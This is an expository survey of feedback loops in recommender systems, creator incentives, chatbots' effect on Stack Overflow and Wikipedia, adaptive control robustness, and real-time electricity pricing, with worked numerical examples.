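Luo and colleagues think the campaign taught the recommender about its users. Suppose that a user would enjoy a feed with a share $\theta$ of celebrity videos, but the recommender believes the right share is $m_0$, which is lower. It shows her few such videos, so it gets little data that could correct the mistake. When new data do arrive, its estimate moves to

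$$(1-\omega)\,m_0+\omega\,\theta$$

where $\omega$ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for more informative data. In the paper's model, changing the policy has a cost, so the platform does so only if the estimate has moved by more than some threshold.

With $\theta=0.5$, $m_0=0.2$ and a threshold of 0.1, ordinary data with $\omega=0.2$ move the estimate by 0.06, too little to change the policy. If the campaign raises $\omega$ to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.15 and the share of celebrity videos rises to 0.35. The share stays there after the campaign ends, and the user watches more because the feed suits her better.

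This account describes behavioural feedback in which the user's tastes never change. The campaign's planners had apparently not expected their clips to act as training data.

Google's method can't be used to tell whether this is right. After the campaign, both groups had the same ranking rule, just as both groups in Google's experiment had a period of identical ads. But a personalised recommender keeps a record of each user, so a lasting difference may come from a change in the person, in the record, or in both.

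Luo and colleagues therefore looked at what the recommender served. Across 38 video categories, those that had often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment tended to gain share, and the relationship was strong. People also watched a larger proportion of their recommendations in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities. If the clips had simply worked as advertisements for celebrities, that increase should have been concentrated in the categories that celebrity fans had often been shown. The campaign had no effect on live-stream viewing, which a different part of the app handles. This counts against the idea that the clips made people fonder of the platform in general.

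Other results fit the theory less well. The share of games in the feed rose by 3.9% of its previous level and stayed there. The share of celebrity videos, which the recommender had supposedly learned about, was 1.5% above its previous level during the campaign and 0.6% above it afterwards, a change from 2.03% of the feed to about 2.04%. The theory also predicts the largest effects on users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups of users are too small to distinguish from chance.

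A simpler explanation is that some people stayed up later during the campaign and kept part of the habit. If feeds at 3 a.m. contain more games and less news than feeds at noon, the treatment group's daily mix would shift even if the recommender had learned nothing. Luo and colleagues argue against this explanation on the grounds that habit would only repeat people's earlier viewing patterns, but that does not hold if the feed differs by time of day. The lack of any effect on live streams is some evidence against the habit explanation, since people awake at 3 a.m. could watch those too.

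The size of the effect is also hard to explain, because a user sees about 400 videos a day, which makes a single boosted clip one of 3,200 recommendations over the eight days. Repeating the experiment with two more groups would help identify the cause. One group would get celebrity clips that don't mention sleep, to separate the effect of the sleep message from the effect of the celebrity. The other would get the sleep clips, but the platform would keep their responses out of the recommender's training data. If the later effect disappeared in that group, the recommender's learning would be the likely cause.

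Interference between the treatment and control groups may have made the measured effect too small. The recommender learns from all users, so control users could have received some of the same changes. Luo and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds, but they expect the spillover to be modest because only 10% of users were in the treatment group and each user's feed depends mostly on their own history. The experiment did not measure sleep.

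### Political attitudes and whole societies

During an election campaign, Guess and colleagues replaced some people's algorithmic feeds with posts in chronological order, in an experiment published in 2023. Luo and colleagues cite it as an example of a drastic intervention, and say that changes of this kind, including deactivating Facebook altogether, reduced use and engagement by roughly 20 to 50%. Attitudes moved much less. According to Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, the experiment by Guess and colleagues found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes. (A filter bubble is a feed so closely fitted to someone's views that other views hardly appear.)

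Barlacchi and colleagues contrast this finding about beliefs with a 2020 study by Ribeiro and colleagues, which found that exposure to extreme content grew along chains of recommendations. The two findings are compatible, because people can be offered extreme videos without being persuaded by them.

A null result on attitudes is fairly good evidence against rapid change. In the opinion model described earlier, ten articles are enough to push a moderate reader close to an extreme. If real people moved that fast, a different feed should soon have made a visible difference. A null result is much weaker evidence against slow change, because switching off an algorithmic feed tests only whether its effect reverses quickly. Someone who has used the feed for years may keep the opinions she formed there long after it is gone.

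Even a very long experiment of this kind would measure only $d$ in the formula above. Suppose a platform ranks angry posts highly, and politicians and newspapers respond by writing more of them. People with a chronological feed read the angrier posts too, and talk to friends and relatives who still have the ranked feed. If this makes everyone three points more hostile to the other side on a scale of 100, and having a ranked feed oneself adds nothing further, then $d=0$ and $g=3$. The experiment would correctly find no difference between the groups, but it would be wrong to conclude that the ranking had no effect on the country.

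A small experiment can also overestimate the benefit of a filter. A filter that hides angry posts from a thousand volunteers may calm them, but if the platform applied it to everyone, authors would have a reason to look for provocations that the filter doesn't catch.

To measure $g$, researchers would have to vary the ranking for whole communities, such as towns or countries, and compare them. The comparison would include shared effects as long as people mostly read and talk to others in their own community. But there are few countries, they differ in many other ways, and each holds a national election only every few years. There are more towns, but their residents read the same national newspapers. Even a rough estimate of the effect on a society is therefore much harder to get than a precise estimate of the effect on individuals.

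### Simulated years of shopping and listening

Simulations can cover years and a whole population, but they have to assume how people behave. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used the real Amazon purchases of 2,191 Americans, sorted into 1,561 product categories, to simulate two further years of shopping. Each simulated customer shops on the same days and buys as many things as the real one did. The customer picks from a list of 20 recommendations with a probability called the adoption rate. Otherwise, the customer picks from a set in which 40% of the products are generally popular, 40% are the customer's own past favourites and 20% are new to them. The recommender retrains every month on the most recent four months of purchases.

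The 2026 paper by the same group repeats the exercise with different recommenders and filters and a longer span of training data. It also adds music listening data from Last.fm. Both papers measure concentration by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if purchases are spread equally over products and approaches 1 if nearly all of them go to one product. The table compares customers who always follow the recommendations with customers who never do, after two years.

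| Simulation | Variety for each person | Concentration across all users | Similarity between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 paper | Higher (Gini 11–35% lower) | Higher for most recommenders | From 33% lower to 110% higher |
| Amazon, 2026 paper | Slightly higher for most recommenders | Higher, in one case from 0.71 to 0.95 | More than doubled with three recommenders |
| Last.fm, 2026 paper | Clearly higher | Little change | At most about 15% higher |

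A recommender can make each person's purchases more varied while making everyone's purchases together more concentrated. If it leads a tea drinker and a cocoa drinker both to try coffee, each of them buys a wider range, and coffee gains at the expense of other drinks. The result depends heavily on the algorithm. In the 2025 paper, an algorithm called LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular products and made customers much more alike, while another, NeuMF, made them less alike and was also the most accurate.

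The 2026 paper also claims that the gain in individual variety is an illusion, but the recommender still increases variety when simulated customers who follow it are compared with those who don't at the same point in time, which is the comparison that measures its effect. At a fixed adoption rate, each customer's purchases do become steadily less varied over time. This happens at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation, so the recommender cannot be the cause. The likely cause is the assumption that 40% of the products a customer considers are her own past favourites, which makes her tend to buy again what she has bought often.

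The measure of individual variety is also open to question, because it covers only the products a person has bought at least once. A customer who buys two products once each has a Gini coefficient of 0, the best possible score. If another customer buys coffee ten times and ten other products once each, her coefficient is 0.41, so she counts as having less variety even though she bought eleven different products.

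Other assumptions limit how far the simulation results apply to a real shop. The simulated customers ignore prices and brands, and sellers never change what they offer. A recommender cannot persuade anyone to buy more in total, because the number of purchases comes from the historical data. Barlacchi and colleagues say their results need checking against long-term data from real platforms.

The field evidence cited in the 2025 paper is mixed. An experiment by Lee and Hosanagar on a real shopping site found the same pattern as in simulation, with more variety for each customer but less across all customers. For music, studies on Spotify found that recommendations reduced the variety of what people listened to, whereas in the Last.fm simulation they increased it. That simulation had only 366 listeners and assumed that, without recommendations, they would choose largely from chart hits and old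 favourites. Real listeners may choose more varied music on their own, in which case the simulation overstates how much variety the recommender adds.

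## Effects on creators, publishers and people who do not use the system

The simulated shops in the previous section never changed what they sold. On a real platform, creators and publishers can see which of their posts get attention, and they make more of that kind. Because the ranking rule influences which posts get attention, the recommender ends up ranking a catalogue that its earlier rankings helped to shape. But its model of users was built on the assumption that the catalogue would stay the same. If the creators and the recommender eventually stop adjusting to each other, the outcome is performatively stable, but it may suit neither the creators nor their audience.

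Companies have trouble testing how a new ranking rule will affect creators before they launch it. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) give two reasons in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*. A platform cannot try the rule on only some creators unless it hides their work from part of the audience. Creators, like users, may also change their behaviour too slowly for a short A/B test to detect.

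### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed the objective of its News Feed, where users spent most of their time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal company documents, describes the new measure, called meaningful social interactions. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji five and a significant comment 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved knew each other. Before multipliers, a post with 20 likes and ten long, angry comments scored 320, more than the 200 scored by a post with 200 likes.

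Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the change would improve users' well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. According to the documents, the change was also a response to a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. By these standards the change largely worked. Time on the site fell, the decline in comments slowed, and in tests from August 2018 the number of daily users mostly improved.

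Publishers and political parties adapted to Facebook's new ranking. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

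Most of this evidence is testimony from people with something to gain by blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and political parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own hostile campaigning. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a digital security firm that measured a 43% increase in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months. But that period began with clashes over Catalan independence, which could have caused the increase without Facebook. Still, the accounts from different countries are consistent with each other and with the behaviour the points rewarded, and Facebook's own data scientists took them seriously enough to propose remedies.

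One remedy was to stop favouring posts that people were likely to reshare in long chains. Early tests showed that this reduced false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook made the change for posts on civic and health topics. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it further if it noticeably reduced meaningful social interactions. By then the company knew about the effect and chose to leave it out of the objective.

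Facebook publicly answered that a ranking change did not cause the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. That is probably true, and it does not contradict the narrower claim in the internal memos that the ranking encouraged publishers and parties to be angrier. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that a team at Facebook worked on limiting the damage. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares for political posts.

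### When creators specialise and when they converge

The Facebook case concerns what the ranking counted. How widely a ranking spreads attention also affects what creators make, and Hron and colleagues study this in what they call an exposure game. As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, each user $c$ and each creator's item $s_i$ is a vector, and their inner product $\langle c,s_i\rangle$ measures how well they match. The probability that the user sees item $i$ is

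$$p_i(c)=\frac{e^{\langle c,s_i\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\langle c,s_j\rangle/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how evenly the platform spreads attention, and is higher for platforms that explore more. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the best match gets nearly all the attention. Each creator chooses an item to get the largest average share of users' attention, and the game is in equilibrium when no creator can gain by changing only their own item.

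Suppose one of ten video channels covers chess and the other nine are general. All users match the general channels at 0.5. Chess fans, who make up 15% of users, match the chess channel at 0.9, and everyone else matches it at 0.1.

| | $\tau=0.1$ | $\tau=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chess channel's share of chess fans' attention | 86% | 14% |
| Its share of other users' attention | 0.2% | 7% |
| Its share overall | 13% | 8% |
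| Its share if it became a general channel | 10% | 10% |

At the low temperature, the chess channel does better by sticking to chess. At the high temperature, the platform shows its videos to many people who don't care for them and too rarely to those who do, so the channel does better by broadening its content. Hron and colleagues prove that when the temperature is high enough, having every creator aim at the average user is close to an equilibrium. At low temperatures, creators defend niches, or there may be no equilibrium and they keep chasing each other's audiences. In simulations with users from real film and music datasets, all the creators converged on the same content at $\tau=1$.

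Exploring more, which is commonly advised for the sake of variety, could reduce the variety of what creators produce. De Pasquale and colleagues explore by adding random articles to a news feed to counter polarisation, and their opinion model assumes that the supply of articles never changes. If writers instead respond as in the exposure game, more exploration could leave fewer distinctive articles to show.

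The cost of making content also matters. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models a platform that always shows each user the best match. A creator can win users through either the genre of the content, which is the direction of its vector $p$, or its quality, which is the vector's length. Making the content costs $\lVert p\rVert^{\beta}$, so costs rise more steeply with quality when $\beta$ is higher.

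Take one viewer who cares only about drama and one who cares only about comedy. A film worth $q$ to just one of them has length $q$ and costs $q^{\beta}$. A film worth $q$ to both has length $\sqrt2\,q$, so its cost per viewer is

$$\frac{(\sqrt2\,q)^{\beta}}{2}=2^{\beta/2-1}\,q^{\beta}$$

The mixed film costs about 0.71 times as much per viewer as a specialised one at $\beta=1$, the same at $\beta=2$, and twice as much at $\beta=4$. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, in this case, an equilibrium in which everyone makes the same genre exists exactly when $\beta$ is at most 2. For two equally large groups whose tastes are an angle $\theta$ apart, the limit is $2/(1-\cos\theta)$, which is 4 at 60 degrees, because similar audiences are easier to please with one film. The limit does not depend on the number of creators. Creators can earn a profit when they specialise in different genres, but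 competition removes it when they all make the same one.

Both models assume that creators understand the ranking and calculate their best response. This is roughly plausible for large channels with analysts, but less so for hobbyists. Hron and colleagues suggest that platforms use such models to audit a ranking before releasing it. When they tried this on film ratings from users who were 71% male, more flexible recommenders gave creators a stronger incentive to make content for men. Nobody has yet checked such a forecast against what creators did on a live platform, and outside researchers rarely have access to the data needed to do so.

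### Putting creators into the reward

If a recommender's choices change the catalogue, the designer can add creators to the specification. Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained a reinforcement learning system called EcoAgent on a reward that combines the user's satisfaction with the creator's (*Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems*, 2021). A weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the creator's satisfaction counts.

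In principle, each recommendation affects every creator, including those not recommended, and a large platform could not compute all these effects. EcoAgent estimates only how much a recommendation benefits the creator it recommends. Zhan and colleagues show that, under a mild condition, this is equivalent to counting the effects on every creator.

EcoAgent was tested in simulations with 50 users and ten creators over 20 steps. Creators who did well made more items and moved towards topics that users liked, while those whose satisfaction fell too low left for good. Satisfaction grew with the logarithm of past attention, so a creator's 11th recommendation raised it about ten times as much as the 101st. EcoAgent therefore favoured less established creators. Compared with a system that ignored creators, EcoAgent with $\lambda$ up to about 0.6 made creators better off with little loss to users,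 and for some values of $\lambda$ users gained as well.

The gain depends on the assumption that creators' satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the attention they receive. When satisfaction rose in proportion to attention instead, there was no advantage in favouring struggling creators, and EcoAgent produced no gain. In another version, half the creators gained more satisfaction than the rest from the same attention. EcoAgent concentrated on that half, which raised creators' total satisfaction but left fewer of them on the platform. A company would need to know how its own creators respond to attention to tell which case applies. The simulation also had no new creators, who might replace those who leave a real platform.

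De Pasquale and colleagues consider guaranteeing creators a minimum of exposure, and argue that such constraints can improve a platform's long-run performance. In their example, two groups of 100 users and one group of 10 each see one creator's work.

| Value to each user | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group 2 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
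| Group 3 (10 users) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If every user sees their favourite creator, the total value is 189. But creator 2 then reaches only 10 of the 210 users, and creators tend to leave if they reach less than 10% of the audience. If creator 2 leaves, the value to each member of group 3 drops from 0.9 to 0.2.

The platform could make it nearly certain that creator 2 stays by guaranteeing them 15% of the audience, or 31.5 users on average. It would then have to show creator 2 to about a fifth of group 2, which would lower the total to about 178. Giving creator 3 the same guarantee would lower it to about 150, even though hardly anyone wants creator 3's content. De Pasquale and colleagues therefore prefer to set each creator's minimum in proportion to how much users value their work. A rule that guarantees 31.5 viewers to creator 2 then guarantees only about half a viewer to creator 3.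 They add that the same minimum for everyone may still be right if an unpopular creator is the only one to represent some point of view.

The guarantee helps group 3, but in this example it does not raise the total. The platform produces a value of 182 per round after creator 2 leaves, compared with 178 if it keeps the guarantee. If group 3 had 20 members instead of 10, keeping creator 2 would produce more, at about 191 against 184. Whether such a rule improves overall performance therefore depends on how many people would miss the creator, and for a very small audience the case for the rule has to rest on fairness.

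### Chatbots and the sites they learn from

Chatbots also have suppliers, the people who write the public text they learn from. When a programmer asks a chatbot for help instead of posting the question on a forum, the answer stays in a private conversation. If enough people do this, the chatbot reduces the supply of new public text that later chatbots could learn from.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, measured this on Stack Overflow, the largest question-and-answer site for programmers. In the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000. They had been declining by about 7,000 a year since 2016, so the researchers compared the site with four others where ChatGPT was harder to use or less helpful: its Russian version, a Chinese counterpart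 and two mathematics forums. Relative to these, posting on Stack Overflow was 25% lower after six months and 15% lower on average over the period.

The comparison accounts for anything that affected all five sites alike, but not for a cause specific to English-speaking programmers, such as a slump in hiring. Two further findings suggest that ChatGPT reduced posting. Posting fell most for the most widely used programming languages, for which the model had the most training text. In a survey of developers, ChatGPT users were less likely to post than otherwise similar people who did not use it.

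Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues concluded that the site was losing more than just simple or poor posts, because the average number of votes per post hardly changed and experts reduced their posting as much as beginners did. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, tracked questions over three years and found that easy ones became scarce first. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The two results are compatible, since experts ask easy questions too. The percentages are also shares of a shrinking total, so if the total fell by more than about 72%, the number of advanced questions fell as well.

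*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compares Stack Overflow in the years before and after ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, users who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers, and users who had mostly asked them began to answer more. Their answers were worded more like those ChatGPT's model produced for the same questions, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. Stack Overflow bans AI-generated text, but some has probably entered the archive. *Coding Alone?* reports a related change on the code-sharing site GitHub, where developers' output became less closely tied to their participation in public reviews and discussions.

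It is less clear how much this harms the chatbots. Han and colleagues found that the easy questions disappeared mainly from subjects with plenty of existing material, where one more answer adds little. New software is a more serious problem because the archive has nothing on it, but people still ask about some of it in public. For example, the share of questions about OpenAI's programming interface grew about nineteenfold. Chatbot companies can also learn from their users' conversations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that those conversations belong to the company, so a market leader could keep learning while its competitors lose a public source. Much of the harm from the loop would then fall on competitors and on people who relied on the open archive.

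The available measurements for Wikipedia and news sites mainly cover readership rather than writing. Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results in May 2024. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compares search visits to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German or French versions of the same articles, and finds a substantial relative decline in English. The comparison rules out a worldwide loss of interest in a topic as the cause, but English speakers may have taken up chatbots faster than German or French speakers, which would produce the same gap. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which both views and edits fell more for Wikipedia articles that overlapped heavily with ChatGPT's answers. Fewer edits directly reduce the supply of new writing.

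The evidence on news is weaker. According to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), publishers were already losing direct visits before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, while visits from search engines stayed roughly stable. Search visits fell afterwards, but Google also changed its main ranking algorithm in August 2024, and the two causes cannot be separated using traffic totals alone.

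Han and colleagues note that Reddit, which people visit for conversation as well as facts, has not seen a comparable decline.

### People who do not use the system

People cannot always avoid a product's effects by not using it. A European voter without a Facebook account still has to choose among parties that may have changed their positions to suit Facebook's ranking. ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China during the Stack Overflow study, but programmers there who read the English site still found fewer new answers because programmers elsewhere had stopped posting.

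People may even use a product because others' use of it would leave them worse off if they abstained. Suppose a student's friends make all their plans on an app. If she didn't use it, she would miss out and be 50 euros a month worse off than if the app did not exist. Using it makes her lose sleep but leaves her only 10 euros a month worse off than if it did not exist, so she uses it.

If a researcher asked a student how much she would need to be paid to give up the app while everyone else stayed on it, she would say 40 euros a month. The researcher might conclude that the app benefits her by that amount. Yet she would pay up to 10 euros a month for everyone, including herself, to leave it. The researcher has to ask about both situations to discover this. The second answer is harder to trust because few students have seen all their friends leave an app at once, and they may misjudge what would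 replace it.

Harm to people who do not use the system can raise its reward, just as a compulsive viewing habit can. If life without the app became even harder, the student would have more reason to stay.

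## Unmodelled dynamics in control engineering and power grids

Nobody can write down how a student's friends or a country's newspapers will respond to an app. Control engineers, who design the systems that steer machines and industrial processes, face a milder form of this problem. Their standard approach is to assume that their model leaves something out, estimate how large the omission could be, and look for a controller that stays stable for any omission up to that size.

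### How large an error a loop can tolerate

Engineers call the machine they are controlling the "plant", and they call any behaviour that their model of it leaves out "unmodelled dynamics". For example, a simple model of a crane may treat the cable as rigid. This works for slow movements but not for fast ones, which make the cable stretch and the load bounce. Many models also become less accurate as movements get faster, so engineers describe errors by frequency, in radians per second (6.3 rad/s is about one cycle per second).

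Control engineers' basic tool for unmodelled dynamics is the small-gain theorem. The gain of a component is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal. According to the theorem, a loop of stable components stays stable if their gains multiply to less than one. Suppose sound from a loudspeaker gets back into the microphone and comes out again half as loud. A clap then produces echoes of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which die away. If the sound comes back 1.1 times as loud, each echo is louder than the last and the loudspeaker howls. The delivery app's retraining settled under the theorem's condition, with $e$ as the gain.

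A loop with a higher gain can also be stable, if the returning signal opposes the original one instead of adding to it. Useful controllers rely on this, since a weak correction achieves little. Engineers therefore apply the theorem to the model's error instead of the whole loop. Let $W(\omega)$ be the largest proportional error the model could have at frequency $\omega$, and let $T(\omega)$ be the fraction of a commanded movement that the plant would carry out if the model were right. A controller that is stable for the model is also stable for every stable error within the limit if

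$$W(\omega)\,|T(\omega)|<1\quad\text{at every }\omega$$

If the crane model may be wrong by up to 10% for slow movements, $T$ can be 1 at those frequencies and the crane can follow slow commands exactly. If the model may be wrong by up to 200% at 20 rad/s, $T$ has to stay below 0.5 at that frequency, so the designer makes the crane respond weakly to fast commands.

This guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of $W$. An engineer can estimate $W$ for a crane by shaking it at a range of frequencies and comparing its response with the model's prediction, but a platform has no comparable way to find out how wrong its model of its creators could be.

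### Adaptive controllers that were stable on paper

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs, so it is a case of behavioural feedback. Around 1980, researchers proved that several such designs were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew how far the plant could lag behind fast inputs. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that the controllers could become unstable when small neglected dynamics made this assumption false.

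In the main simulations, the plant takes about a second to respond, and the neglected part reacts about fifteen times as fast. The controller multiplies the target by one setting and the measured output by another, the feedback gain. It changes each setting at a rate proportional to the current error times the signal that setting multiplies. If the model were complete, any amount of corrective feedback would be safe. With the neglected part included, a standard stability test limits the feedback gain to about 17, and the controller started with a gain of 0.65.

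| Target | Disturbance in the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillates at 16.1 rad/s | None | Unstable |
| Oscillates at 8 rad/s | None | No instability seen |
| Constant | Oscillates at 16.1 rad/s | Unstable |
| Constant | Oscillates at 8 rad/s | Settings drift, then unstable |
| Zero | Constant | Settings drift, then unstable |

At 16.1 rad/s the plant's output lags its input by half a cycle, so each correction adds to the error. The adaptation keeps strengthening the correction until the total gain around the loop exceeds one.

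At 8 rad/s the lag is smaller and the failure is slower. The disturbance appears in both the measured output and the error, which the controller multiplies together. An oscillation times itself is never negative, so the product averages above zero and the feedback gain keeps moving in the same direction. Meanwhile the output seems to settle into a small, steady oscillation, so someone watching only the output would think the controller was working until the gain crossed the limit. Halving the disturbance that remains in the output makes the failure take four times as long but does not prevent it.

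Karl Johan Åström, a Swedish control engineer, offered a different explanation in a commentary printed with the paper. A constant target provides only enough information to determine one setting, but this controller was adjusting two. In the simulated plant, a feedback gain of 0.65 holds the output at the target if the other setting is 1.15. A gain of 10 with a setting of 10.5 also works, as does a gain of 20 with 20.5, but the last pair is unstable when the neglected dynamics are included. With a constant target, all these pairs fit the data equally well, so a disturbance can push the settings along the line of such pairs from a safe one to an unsafe one.

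Åström's remedy was to ensure that the data are informative. Engineers can vary the target slowly, add small deliberate perturbations, or switch off adaptation when the data are uninformative. Reinforcement learning agents explore for a similar reason. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that such variation helps, but warned that it may allow for only extremely small modelling errors.

In a 1983 report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. They softened this in the 1985 version, accepting the algorithms where engineers could guarantee stability in some other way, for example by switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

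More robust designs followed. In *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) proved a condition under which a slowly adapting controller stays stable. Rohrs and Åström worked on the problem together, with Stein, in *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985). A later method, projection, keeps the controller's settings within fixed limits regardless of the data. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, uses projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose states the controller can measure, with aircraft as the intended application.

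In the example above, capping the feedback gain at 10 would have stopped the drift well short of 17. But the designer needs a rough idea of what the model leaves out to choose that cap, so projection only reduces the knowledge required.

### When suppressing one disturbance amplifies another

Even with a perfect model, feedback cannot suppress every disturbance. Let the sensitivity $S(\omega)$ be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at frequency $\omega$, so that at 0.1 only a tenth of it gets through. A theorem named after the American engineer Hendrik Bode states that

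$$\int_0^{\infty}\ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega=0$$

The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, and the two areas have to cancel.

Suppose a camera mount on a boat reduces all shaking between 0 and 10 rad/s to a tenth. This contributes $10\times\ln 0.1$, or about −23, to the integral. If the offsetting amplification is spread over the next 20 rad/s, the logarithm has to average $23/20=1.15$ there, which is amplification by a factor of about 3.2. The picture sways much less with the waves, but footsteps on the deck, at about two a second, shake it more than they would without the mount.

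The designer could try to spread the amplification over a much wider range, such as the next 1,000 rad/s, where it would average only about 2%. The small-gain condition usually prevents this, because it requires the controller to be weak at frequencies where unmodelled dynamics make the model unreliable. If the model is unreliable above 30 rad/s, the weak controller leaves disturbances there roughly unchanged, and the amplification has to fall mainly between 10 and 30 rad/s.

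The theorem applies only to a linear loop whose settings do not change over time and which is stable once the controller is running. The loop's response must also fall off fast enough at high frequencies, as it does in most real hardware because sensors and motors add their own delays. An idealised loop whose response falls off more slowly can reduce disturbances at every frequency. The trade-off is worse if the plant is unstable without control. For a self-balancing scooter whose tilt would grow at a rate of 2 per second, the integral is $2\pi$ instead of zero, and the average factor in the example rises from 3.2 to about 4.3.

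Bode's integral gives an exact case in which a controller that suppresses a disturbance at some frequencies amplifies it at others. The theorem applies to one signal inside one modelled loop, so it does not show that optimised systems in general must shift harm onto users or neighbours. No similar rule fixes the total harm to a population. Insulating a house, for instance, lowers both the family's bill and the peak load on the grid.

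### Electricity prices that respond to demand

Economists have long recommended charging households the wholesale price of electricity as it changes through the day, so that they use less when supply is scarce. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, point out that this creates a feedback loop in which the price changes demand, demand changes the cost of generation, and that cost sets the next price.

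In their basic model, the grid operator knows what electricity costs to produce but not how much consumers value it. Every few minutes the operator assumes that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one, and sets the price at the cost of producing one more unit at that level of demand. Consumers then adjust their use to the new price. Like the delivery app when it retrains, the operator ignores how demand will respond to the new price.

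What happens next depends on the elasticities of demand and supply. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which consumption falls when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which production rises. Suppose supply has an elasticity of 0.5, so producing 1% more raises the price by 2%. The table starts with a price 10% too high and follows it for two intervals.

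| Elasticity of demand | Ratio to supply | Price at first | One interval later | Two intervals later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 10% too high | 6% too low | 3.6% too high |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 10% too high | 15% too low | 22.5% too high |

Roozbehani and colleagues prove that prices settle from any starting point if the ratio of the two elasticities stays below 1 at every price. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one of their examples, the ratio reaches 2 at some prices, but the market is still stable because part of the demand does not respond to price. For small disturbances, stability depends on the ratio at the equilibrium price.

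They also simulated a day on a grid with an average demand of about 4 gigawatts and a new price every five minutes. In one market, where nearly all demand responded to the price, volatility was 51 times as high as without real-time pricing, and the system was practically unstable. In another, where most demand did not respond, volatility was 2.3 times as high as without real-time pricing. The two markets also had different costs and consumers, so participation alone does not explain the contrast. However, the theory also supports the conclusion that exposing a small part of the population to real-time prices does little harm.

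Better forecasting from past demand helped only a little. In the simulations, no such forecast could settle the market from every starting point once the ratio exceeded about 1.05, although some could settle it from prices near equilibrium at ratios of up to about 3.

The model leaves out capacity limits on power lines and generators, as well as uncertainty in supply. Roozbehani and colleagues say that responsive demand may be desirable when supply fluctuates a good deal, as it does with wind power. The market would also be less volatile if consumers could change their use only gradually. So the paper does not show that real-time prices would destabilise a particular grid, but it does show that batteries and automatic devices that help each household avoid high prices also raise the ratio on which everyone's stability depends. A device that minimises its owner's bill takes the price as given,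 so its contribution to that ratio is exogenous to its optimisation.

### Thermostats that switch on together

Thousands of thermostats normally switch their heaters or coolers on and off at different times, so their total demand is fairly steady. Grid operators can switch these devices off briefly when power is short, but this also removes the randomness that kept demand steady.

*Safe Protocols for Generating Power Pulses with Heterogeneous Populations of Thermostatically Controlled Loads* (2012) simulates a population of cooling units that normally uses 60 megawatts. A signal switches them all off for ten minutes, and demand drops to zero. Many rooms become too warm during that time, so when the thermostats regain control, more units start at once than were running before, and demand rises to more than 100 megawatts.

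Small changes in the target temperature can cause similar swings if every unit receives them at the same time. Bendtsen and Sridharan (2013), in *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, designed a rule that lets each unit drift out of step with the rest, without central management or communication between units. They proved that the rule works for identical units, and in simulations it also damped the swings in a mixed population.

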